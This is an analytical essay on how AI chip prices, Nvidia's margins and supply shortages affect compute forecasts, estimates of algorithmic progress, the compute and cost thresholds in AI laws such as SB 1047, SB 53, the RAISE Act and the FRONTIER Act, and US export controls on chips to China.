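| Epoch AI, 2026 | Multiplies growth in spending by 30% growth in performance per dollar | Past changes continue |

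A single price per unit of computation also hides differences between buyers. Dean estimates that Microsoft spent $39,000 on AI servers per H100-equivalent in 2024, while Google, which uses its own TPUs, spent $22,000. Dividing Google's $22 billion in spending by Microsoft's price would give about 560,000 H100-equivalents instead of Dean's estimate of a million.

### When a lower price buys more chips

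The market is spending-limited if buyers' budgets determine how much compute they acquire, and supply-limited if the number of chips that factories can make determines it. In either case

*computing power sold = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (what factories can make)*

Dean expects factories to make chips equivalent to 60 million H100s in 2027. The table compares two possible budgets for that year and shows the effect of a 20% price cut.

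| Buyers' total budget | Price per H100-equivalent | What buyers can afford | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $15,000 | 67 million | 60 million |
| $1 trillion | $12,000 | 83 million | 60 million |
| $600 billion | $15,000 | 40 million | 40 million |
| $600 billion | $12,000 | 50 million | 50 million |

With a budget of $600 billion, the price cut adds 10 million H100-equivalents. With $1 trillion, it adds none and saves buyers $180 billion. But buyers would probably compete for the same chips and bid the price up to about $16,700, or sellers would ration them.

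In a shortage, forecasters cannot treat spending and performance per dollar as independent. If Nvidia raises its prices by 15% and sells the same chips, spending rises by 15%, performance per dollar falls by 13%, and computing power does not change. A forecaster who sees the higher spending but keeps the old trend in performance per dollar will overestimate computing power by 15%. Estimating computing power from wafers, memory and electricity is safer.

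A single developer can be limited by its budget even when chip supply limits the world as a whole, because a developer with more money can outbid the others. Forecasts of the most capable models therefore depend on how the leading developers' budgets compare with everyone else's. A general price cut during a shortage might slow the leaders if sellers then ration chips more evenly.

### Which limit applied in 2026

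Sales figures alone cannot show whether buyers' budgets or factory capacity limited chip sales, since spending equals price times quantity in both cases. Rental prices are better evidence. According to Epoch AI, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026 by May. Meanwhile, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If budgets had been the limit, so much new supply would have pushed rental prices down.

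Anthropic's behaviour also suggests a shortage. It agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor. The deal covers at least 300,000 H100-equivalents and costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Nvidia itself forecast a shortfall of roughly $100 billion for the following year, according to Martin (2026) in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*.

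Budgets may also be starting to matter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in June that the combined capital spending of the five hyperscalers was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Spending beyond operating cash flow has to come from savings, loans or new shareholders. By late 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", although Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) on AI chips, updated on 18 November, still described demand as outstripping supply.

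The market has probably changed regime more than once. H100 rents fell until October 2025, and budgets may have been the limit during that period. Rents then rose for months. A few weeks of falling rents could be the start of another loose period or a pause while buyers wait for Vera Rubin. Forecasts more than a year or two ahead need to allow for both regimes.

Epoch AI's capacity estimates also depend partly on prices, because it uses prices to help count Nvidia and AMD chips. If Nvidia raised prices by 15% and Epoch AI did not notice, 2.5-fold growth in computing power would look like 2.9-fold growth.

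Supply forecasts avoid this problem but have other errors. Dean projected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by then. But growth has since been faster than Dean expected. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If it grew that fast throughout 2026, the stock would reach about 52 million by December, compared with the 40 million Dean projected. Dean also thought that wafers were very unlikely to limit production before 2028, but SemiAnalysis reported a shortage of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026.

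Electricity supply can also limit how fast companies install chips. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, found that Google had better control of its chip supply than the other hyperscalers but could not install TPUs as fast as it wanted, mainly because it lacked power. Google sometimes took up to three years to agree a contract with a new data-centre supplier. Building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, according to Epoch AI's dashboard.

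Forecasters can also estimate compute from data centres' power capacity, without using prices. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From the power needs of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI estimated that this capacity could support about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 are broadly consistent with these estimates. If its capacity grew steadily during the year, that spending works out at roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. A forecaster who had only the spending figure and assumed a price of $3 would have underestimated OpenAI's compute by a third.

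### How long the leaders can outgrow the chip supply

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. Other developers, such as Google DeepMind, are also growing, so the two companies' share might stop rising sooner.

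After that, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the world's. If chips become 49% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year for the world's stock of compute to keep quadrupling annually. From Epoch AI's suggested starting point of about $1 trillion in 2027, or roughly 1% of world output, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029.

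Lower margins would help only briefly. If Nvidia gave up its whole margin, the 2029 bill would fall to about $4.8 trillion, but spending growth would bring it back to $7.2 trillion about five months later.

### How much time a fall in margins is worth

Some AI forecasters use a rough breakdown in which a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $34 billion, including $22 billion for Nvidia's products, and the rest pays for the building, power and cooling. The Nvidia figure is consistent with Dean's estimate that each Blackwell GPU needs about 1,700 watts of data-centre power. At that rate, a gigawatt would support about 590,000 GPUs, which would cost $21 billion to $24 billion at $35,000 to $40,000 each.

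At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia's production costs are $5.5 billion of the $22 billion and its gross profit is $16.5 billion. Without that profit, the data centre would cost $33.5 billion, so the same budget would buy 1.49 times as much computing power. The time this saves depends on how fast compute would have grown anyway:

*years gained = ln(increase in what the budget buys) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute)*

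| Nvidia's margin falls from 75% to | Computing power from the same budget | Time gained at 5× a year | At 2.5× a year | At 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.20× | 1.3 months | 2.4 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 1.28× | 1.9 months | 3.3 months | 7 months |
| 25% | 1.42× | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 10 months |
| 0% | 1.49× | 3.0 months | 5.2 months | 12 months |

The recent growth rate of training compute is 5×. It could fall to roughly 2.5× if developers' compute grew only as fast as chip sales, and to 1.5× if their budgets stopped growing and only chips improved. A fall in margins therefore matters most when AI investment has stalled. Margins are also most likely to fall then, because Nvidia would have spare chips to sell.

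The table assumes that budgets are the limit. In a shortage, every entry for time gained would be close to zero.

Cutting Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% halves its price, which gives more than 60% of the benefit of cutting the margin to zero, measured on a log scale. This helps forecasters because strong rivals could plausibly push a chip company's margin down to 50%, but not to zero.

Some forecasts treat the markup of 4 as a possible fourfold gain in compute, which would equal ten months of growth at 5× a year or nearly three and a half years at 1.5×. Both estimates are about three and a half times too high, because buildings, power equipment and other suppliers' products would cost the same without the markup. Electricity and staff, which the $50 billion excludes, would reduce the gain further.

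Other firms in the supply chain also earn margins. If half of Nvidia's $5.5 billion in production costs were profit for TSMC, the memory makers and others, removing that profit too would raise the gain from 1.49× to 1.63×. At growth of 5× a year, the difference equals less than three weeks of growth.

The largest buyers may already have received part of the gain. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia invests in AI developers to avoid cutting its prices, and that this saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia chips without its using any TPUs. If the saving is 30% of the $22 billion, OpenAI gets 1.15 times as much computing power for its money. If it is 30% of the full cost of its computing, OpenAI gets 1.43 times as much, almost what it would get if Nvidia gave up its whole margin. Both figures are probably too high, because Nvidia receives shares in return. But a developer that has already had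 a discount will gain less from a later price cut.

By contrast, a 15% increase in Nvidia's prices would raise the cost of the data centre by about 7%. That would delay a budget-limited developer by two weeks at growth of 5× a year and by two months at 1.5×.

These delays and gains refer to physical compute, and they change the date of an AI capability by less if algorithms are also improving. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year and fivefold annual growth in physical compute, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and removing Nvidia's margin brings the capability forward by less than two months. If physical compute grows 1.5-fold a year, removing the margin brings it forward by about three months, compared with a year if algorithms did not improve.

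The effect of markups is small compared with other uncertainties in these forecasts. The choice of price-performance series alone can change a five-year projection by a factor of two, more than the whole gain from removing Nvidia's margin.

### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Chip prices also affect estimates of algorithmic progress, which is harder to observe than spending. Researchers often calculate it by subtracting the effect of better hardware from the total improvement. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, did this for the cost of running AI models between April 2024 and November 2025.

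The researchers multiplied the tokens that each model used on a test by the price of those tokens, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, this cost fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. Some of that drop came from AI developers cutting their margins, so the researchers repeated the calculation with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition between the companies that host these models should keep prices close to the cost of the GPUs. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on a science test and 4.7-fold on a maths test.

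Gundlach and colleagues then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left algorithmic progress of about 3.2-fold. They divided by 1.43 because they assumed that the price of a given level of hardware performance falls by 30% a year, a figure they took from Rahman. But Rahman's main finding is that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year. That is a price fall of only 23%, so the divisor should be 1.30. The table shows how much the result depends on the divisor.

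| Source of the hardware figure | Hardware improvement per year | Algorithmic progress, science test | Algorithmic progress, maths test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, as a 30% rise in performance per dollar | 1.30× | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| Rahman, as Gundlach and colleagues used it | 1.43× | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Epoch AI's chips sold, whole series | 1.49× | 3.1× | 3.1× |
| Epoch AI's chips sold, April 2024 to October 2025 | 1.80× | 2.6× | 2.6× |

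The last row matches the period of the study best, but it covers only new chips. Companies also run models on older chips, so their costs probably improved less than 1.80-fold. Statistical uncertainty is larger than any of these differences. The 90% confidence interval for the science test runs from 1.5 to 6.8. When the study included every open-weight model, not only those that set a record for cost or score, the science test showed no algorithmic progress.

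Using open-weight models removes the AI developer's margin but not Nvidia's or the cloud firm's, because the cost of a GPU includes both. A change in those margins therefore distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress unless the hardware figure captures it. Suppose algorithms and chips improve exactly as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, but a shortage raises GPU rents by 30% in a year. The cost of a given score would fall only 3.5-fold instead of 4.6-fold. Dividing by 1.43 for hardware would then give algorithmic progress of 2.5-fold, which would look like a slowdown in AI research although only rents had changed.

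Misattributing progress between hardware and algorithms distorts a forecast when the forecaster expects the two to behave differently. If the forecaster only extrapolates the total, the two errors cancel. Dean expects AI systems to multiply the pace of AI research by four in early 2027. Suppose algorithmic progress is really 2.6-fold a year but the forecaster believes it is 3.2-fold. Fitting four years of progress into one would then produce a 46-fold gain in reality and a 105-fold gain in the forecast, so a 23% error would grow to more than a factor of two.

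Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the FLOP a model needs instead of the dollars it costs. But AI companies rarely publish the FLOP their models use, while anyone can look up their prices.

### Whether high margins speed up chip progress

A lower markup makes today's chips cheaper, but it could also slow the improvement of future chips. Nvidia pays for research out of its gross profit, so a large enough price cut would leave less money for the next generation. At current sales volumes, though, Nvidia could cut its prices by about two-thirds before it made an operating loss.

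Competition might instead make Nvidia spend more on research. Intel's markup fell through the late 1990s, yet its chips improved faster than before. This is only one case, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that chip progress depends on very high margins.

High margins also attract competitors. Patel and colleagues estimate that a TPU v7 costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a GB200 and has roughly 10% lower peak speed. They think an outside customer pays up to 30% less than for a GB200, even after Google adds its own margin. Nvidia's margin lets Google make a good profit while undercutting Nvidia. Without it, Google would have had much less reason to sell TPUs to outside customers.

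Nvidia's investments slow this process. According to Patel and colleagues, neoclouds in which Nvidia owns shares have an incentive not to install TPUs or AMD's chips. Much of the TPU hosting business has therefore gone to former cryptocurrency miners, which already have sites with power connections.

In a shortage, new chip designers add little computing power in the short run, because they need the same wafers and memory as Nvidia. Supply grows only when somebody builds more factories, so it matters which company receives the profits. Memory makers that earn more from high-bandwidth memory have both the money and a reason to expand. TSMC gains less of both from the shortage because it has kept its wafer prices fairly stable. Nvidia's profits increase supply only if Nvidia spends them on it, for example through the $279 billion of supply commitments it had made by July 2026. For forecasts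 that count factories, the share of Nvidia's margin that goes into such contracts could therefore affect the number of chips in 2028 more than the margin itself does.

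## Compute thresholds written in operations and in dollars

Legislators have tried three measures for deciding which developers of advanced AI to regulate: the number of operations used to train a model, the cost of that computing, and the developer's revenue. A threshold in operations stays the same when chip prices change, but fewer developers can afford to reach it when computing is expensive. With a threshold in dollars, higher prices reduce the number of operations needed to reach it. Revenue has little direct connection to chip prices.

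### The tests in law and in proposals

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. According to the law firm Davis Polk, both counts include fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the American thresholds to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

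California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

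Both states first tried to write the cost of computing into law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Under an earlier version, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, developers would calculate the cost using the "average market price of cloud compute at the start of training", as they reasonably assessed it.

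New York went further and enacted a cost test, but replaced it before it took effect. According to a summary on JD Supra, the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, and it exempted universities doing academic research. The Act also covered distilled models, small models that learn from the output of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

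The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July, brings back dollar thresholds. It keeps the 10²⁶-operation threshold and adds two tiers based on revenue and on development spending over the previous 36 months.

| Law or bill | Operations | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | In force |
| SB 1047 (California) | 10²⁶ | $100 million of computing, at market price | Vetoed in 2024 |
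| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ | $500 million annual revenue, for the heaviest duties | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York), as signed | 10²⁶ | $100 million of computing in total; $5 million for a distilled model | Amended before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | $500 million annual revenue, for the heaviest duties | From January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, $1 billion of spending and $50 million of revenue; upper tier, $10 billion and $5 billion | Proposed |

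Two newer federal bills may use other definitions. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act in November without stating a threshold (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. A coverage threshold matters more in such a bill, because a covered developer could not release its model without permission.

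### What 10²⁶ operations cost

Large training runs achieve only part of a chip's peak speed, and 35% is a reasonable assumption. At the H100's peak of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the number of GPU-hours needed for 10²⁶ operations is then

*10²⁶ ÷ (0.35 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 80 million*

At a chip rent of $1.25 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million, so SB 1047's operations and cost thresholds coincide. At higher rents, any model above 10²⁶ operations also costs more than $100 million, and the cost test has no effect. At lower rents, some models above 10²⁶ operations cost less than $100 million, and the bill does not cover them.

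Rents have mostly been higher. A reasonable range for 2026 is $2 to $2.80 an hour. The low end is roughly the 2025 average, and the high end allows for the 40% rise that ended in May. Newer chips do the same work for less. At May 2026 rents, an H100-hour of computing on Nvidia's GB300 cost about $1.39.

A company that designs its own chips pays much less. On Google's TPU v7, the same training takes about 35 million chip-hours. If each chip runs constantly for four years, those chip-hours cost $12 million at the price Google pays for the chips. Adding a share of the other equipment, the building and the electricity, at the costs of a typical one-gigawatt data centre, raises the total to about $44 million.

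| How the training is paid for | Cost per H100-hour of work | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Rented H100s, high estimate for 2026 | $2.80 | $225 million |
| Rented H100s, 2025 average | $2.00 | $160 million |
| Rented GB300s, May 2026 | $1.39 | $111 million |
| Price at which the two tests coincide | $1.25 | $100 million |
| Google's own TPUs, all costs | $0.55 | $44 million |
| Google's own TPUs, chips only | $0.15 | $12 million |

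Suppose a start-up rents H100s at $2 an hour while Google runs the same training on its own TPUs. If the law counts what each company spends, the start-up is $60 million over the threshold and Google is $56 million under it. The law would then cover the start-up's model but not Google's, even though Google is one of the world's richest companies.

Nvidia's profit accounts for part of this difference. Its gross profit on an H100, spread over four years of constant use, is about 53 cents an hour, or $43 million of the start-up's $160 million. The cloud firm's margin and the H100's age explain much of the rest.

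The American laws count operations without regard to how many bits each one uses. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would therefore need only 40 million GPU-hours to reach the operation threshold, if it ran at the same share of peak speed. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $80 million, so a developer that rented all its chips could fall below a $100 million cost test.

### Market price, amount paid and internal cost

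SB 1047 would have treated the start-up and Google alike, because it priced all computing at the market rate for cloud services. It also fixed that price at the start of training, so a later change in rental rates could not bring a model under the law halfway through. But the developer would still have had to choose a market price. 10²⁶ operations would cost $160 million at the rental rate for H100s and $111 million at the rate for GB300s. A 10% fall in the GB300 rate would bring the lower cost down to the threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid the law would then have a good reason to argue that GB300s were the right comparison.

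A minimum cost can be redundant if a rule also sets a minimum number of operations. The final version of SB 1047 covered fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million of computing. That many operations takes 24 million H100-hours, which costs more than $10 million unless an H100 rents for less than 42 cents an hour.

By contrast, New York's $5 million limit for distilled models had no accompanying operation count, so cost alone determined which models it covered. At $2 an hour, $5 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. At Google's internal cost of about 55 cents, it buys about 11 × 10²⁴, nearly four times as many.

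The FRONTIER Act uses a broader measure, "amounts paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. This probably includes salaries as well as chips, so the total depends less on the price of computing. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion over three years, $8 billion of it on rented Nvidia chips. A company that did the same computing on its own chips for 44% less, the saving SemiAnalysis estimated for Google's TPUs, would spend about $6.5 billion in total and stay below the top tier.

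Buying chips instead of renting them could also affect when a developer crosses the threshold. The Act counts amounts when a company pays or incurs them, even if its accountants spread the expense over several years. A company that buys $2 billion of chips for AI development would seem to cross the $1 billion threshold immediately, and the purchase would drop out of the total after 36 months even if the chips were still running. A company that rents the same chips for $500 million a year would reach $1 billion after two years and stay above it while it kept renting.

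Nvidia's support for its customers complicates any test based on payments. If Nvidia cuts a developer's bill by $200 million, the developer's counted spending falls by $200 million. If Nvidia instead overpays by $200 million for shares in the developer, the developer benefits just as much but its counted spending stays the same. Payments between affiliates raise a similar problem, since Google's cloud business could charge its AI researchers a market rent for TPUs or nothing at all. The FRONTIER Act adds up the spending of affiliated companies, which should discourage companies from manipulating these charges, but someone still has to decide how much of a shared data centre counts as AI development.

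These definitions matter little for the largest developers. Even if only a third of Anthropic's recent computing bill of almost $10 billion a quarter went on development, the company would reach the top tier's $10 billion line in about three quarters. The definitions matter most for companies near the lower line, which face substantial new duties if they cross it. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit, and very large ones must also hire an independent organisation to assess their safeguards. The penalty is up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

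### How many models cross each line

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected total training compute and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (both are 90% ranges). In the same year, Epoch AI projected that about ten notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

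Fewer companies than models would face new duties, because each leading developer releases several models. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says that it focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models. Keeping that focus depends mainly on the Act's financial tiers, because 10²⁶ operations will not stay expensive. Renting H100s for that many operations costs $160 million, which would fall to about $22 million in five years if performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, or to $43 million at 30% a year. Training at the EU's threshold already costs about $16 million.

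The two ranges from Kumar and Manning allow a rough test of how much chip prices matter. Their midpoints (on a log scale) are 178 models above 10²⁵ operations and 82 above 10²⁶. Moving the threshold up tenfold therefore cuts the count by a bit more than half, which implies that

*number of models above a threshold ∝ threshold^−0.34*

At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so about 96 models would exceed a cost test at that price. If Nvidia gave up its whole margin, the price of computing would fall by about a third. The effect would depend on whether budgets or the supply of chips limit developers.

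| Situation | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Models above $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 82 | 96 |
| After it, if budgets are the limit | 93 | 96 |
| After it, if chip supply is the limit | 82 | 84 |

If compute prices fall and budgets are the limit, developers spend the same money on larger models, so more models pass the operation threshold while the number above the cost threshold stays the same. If supply is the limit, the models stay the same size but cost less, so a dozen drop below the cost threshold. A shortage has the opposite effect. With a fixed supply of chips, a 40% rise in rents, like the one that ended in May 2026, would raise the number of models above $100 million from 96 to 107 without any change to the models themselves.

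The choice of price-performance series has a similar effect. Growth of 49% a year rather than 30% gives developers 1.5 times as much computing per dollar after three years. If budgets were the limit, this would also add about 11 models above 10²⁶ operations.

These changes are small compared with the forecast range of 45 to 148 models. But the calculation uses an average slope between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and the slope is probably steeper near 10²⁶, where models are rarer. If it were twice as steep, the price cut would add about 25 models instead of 11. Either way, the number of models above a fixed threshold depends more on how much developers spend than on chip margins.

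Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while fixed thresholds would capture more each year. Chip prices have almost no effect on a relative threshold, because a general price change affects the largest run and its competitors alike.

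### For and against a cost test

The main argument for a cost test is that it spares small developers. A university or young company with $5 million to spend cannot cross a $100 million threshold however cheap chips become, but cheaper chips could eventually let it train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that can spend $100 million on one model can also probably afford to write a safety plan and hire an auditor. Similar concerns shaped the revenue test. According to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis, legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exempt start-ups based on either revenue or research spending, though Anthropic's own revenue is far too high for it to qualify.

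A fixed cost threshold also corresponds to more operations as computing gets cheaper. If rents start at $2 and performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, $100 million would buy 10²⁶ operations after about 14 months and more than seven times as many five years after that. From the 14-month point, the cost test would have replaced the operation count as the effective limit under SB 1047, without any new legislation.

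This adjustment may be too generous. Algorithms also improve, by perhaps three times a year, so the effective compute that $100 million buys would grow about 4.5-fold a year. A model just below the threshold in the second year would be far more capable than one just below it in the first. If the aim is to cover any model that could help someone make a weapon, a fixed dollar threshold becomes less suitable each year. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the number of operations that triggers the law has to rise, and it might need to rise faster than a fixed dollar threshold allows. Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because he thought that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be as dangerous. That objection also applies to thresholds written in operations.

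Cost is also harder to check than operations. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the length of a training run can estimate the operations fairly well, but would need to see private contracts to estimate what the developer paid. SB 1047 would have relied on the developer's own assessment of market prices. A regulator could avoid some of this by publishing a standard price per operation each year, but a $100 million threshold would then be an operation count that changes annually.

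Spending tests work better when they cover a whole company. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should depend mainly on the developer, and suggest annual spending on AI research or computing as a possible trigger. A company cannot easily avoid such a test by splitting one large training run into several, and the total includes experiments and other work that a single model's operation count would miss. The test still favours companies that make their own chips, though by less if it also counts salaries and other costs.

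A revenue threshold does not require pricing compute, but it can miss developers with plenty of money and no customers. A start-up that raises $5 billion and trains a model with 10²⁷ operations before selling anything would not be a large developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have required a company to have some revenue to count as a frontier developer at all.

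### Updating the numbers

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its thresholds, taking into account more efficient hardware and algorithms, changes in training costs, and inflation. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years but could not lower them.

That makes sense for the operation count, because as computing gets cheaper, less advanced models cross the threshold. But cheaper computing can also drop developers below the spending thresholds. Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion over three years, including $900 million on computing, and the price of computing falls by a third. If the developer does the same work, its spending falls to about $900 million and it leaves the large tier. To keep covering it, the Under Secretary would have to lower the threshold, which the July version does not allow. Developers' budgets have grown so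 quickly that few would drop out this way, but it could happen in a downturn.

The same choice of units arises in the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would let the government's AI testing centre require limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on growth in "inputs to the development of frontier models". Unlike a limit on operations, a limit on spending would allow more computing power if Nvidia cut its prices. If the centre let a developer double its spending each year, and performance per dollar grew by 49%, the developer's computing power could triple. If Nvidia also cut its margin from 75% to 60% that year, the same budget would buy about 1.2 times as much computing power, and the total growth could be about 3.6-fold.

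## Export controls and the price of compute

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules set technical limits, much as AI laws count training operations, but part of their effect is to raise the price of compute. Chinese companies can still buy slower American chips, Huawei chips or smuggled chips, or use data centres abroad, but they often pay more for each FLOP. The extra cost depends partly on Nvidia's margin and on how scarce chips are elsewhere.

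### What the rules limit

Since October 2023 the rules have used TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Selling a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The density test stops a designer from replacing one fast chip with several small ones that each stay under the TPP limit. A lower band of restrictions starts at a TPP of 2,400. The H100's TPP is about 15,800.

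Nvidia has designed chips to fit each version of the rules. The 2022 rules limited the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. After the 2023 rules ended those sales, Nvidia offered the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 is just below the lower band.

The table uses Epoch AI's prices and performance-per-dollar scores (H100 in 2025 = 1). The last column compares each chip with the best-value Nvidia chip available to buyers elsewhere.

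| Chip sold in China | Period | Typical price | Performance per dollar | Cost per unit of TPP, relative to Nvidia's best elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | $25,000–35,000 | about 0.8 | About the same |
| H20 | 2024 | $12,200 | 0.31 | 2.9 times (H100) |
| H20 | Early 2025 | $11,400 | 0.32 | 5.4 times (GB200) |
| H200 | 2026, case by case | about $26,000 | 1.00 | 2.3 times (GB300) |

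The H800 cost Chinese buyers about as much per FLOP as the H100 cost everyone else, at least at official prices. The H20 had 15% of the H100's rated speed at 44% of its price, so it cost about three times as much per unit of performance. The gap widened when Nvidia released Blackwell, because other buyers got a better chip while the performance limit on chips sold to China stayed the same. In the first quarter of 2025, the H20 accounted for about 11% of spending on AI chips and 2% of the computing power sold.

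### Why the H20 was better than its rating

TPP measures how fast a chip calculates, but a chip running a language model often spends its time waiting for memory. It can process a user's whole prompt at once, which uses a lot of computing speed. It then writes the answer one token at a time, reading most of the model from memory for each token. The speed of this second stage depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second.

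The H20 has about 4,000 GB a second of memory bandwidth, compared with 3,350 for the H100. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 2.7 times as much bandwidth in H20s as in H100s. The cheaper chip to use therefore depended on the job. The table shows the cost of doing the same job on H20s, according to the share of its time on an H100 that would be limited by computing speed rather than memory.

| Share of an H100's time limited by computing speed | Cost on H20s, relative to H100s |
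|---|---|
| 100% | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | The same |
| 0% | 0.4 times |

These figures count only the price of the chips. They make the H20 look cheaper than it was, because a buyer who needs more chips also needs more servers and electricity. Training is mostly limited by computing speed and by connections between chips, so the threefold disadvantage is a reasonable estimate for that use. For generating long answers, the H20 may have been a bargain.

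US officials later added memory bandwidth to the limits. The licence requirement that stopped H20 sales in April 2025 also covered other chips with similar memory bandwidth. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, eased its policy only for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second.

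### Cutting prices and absorbing levies

A seller with a large margin can offset a technical limit by charging less. To match the H100's performance per dollar in 2024, Nvidia would have had to sell the H20 for about $4,200. The H20 probably cost about $3,600 to make, judging by the rough $3,320 estimate for the H100 and the H20's slightly larger memory. Nvidia could therefore have matched the H100 and still covered its production costs. By early 2025, it would have had to sell the H20 for about $2,200 to match the GB200, below the H20's estimated production cost.

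Nvidia could have cut the H20's price much further than it did. Epoch AI estimates that the price fell by only 7% between 2024 and 2025, so the high price per FLOP in China came partly from the export controls and partly from Nvidia's pricing. A tougher competitor could have forced the price down without any change in the rules.

The US government has also taken a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from chips such as the H20 in return for permission to sell them there. When President Trump allowed sales of the H200, he first asked for 50%, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that he suggested 15% and accepted 25%.

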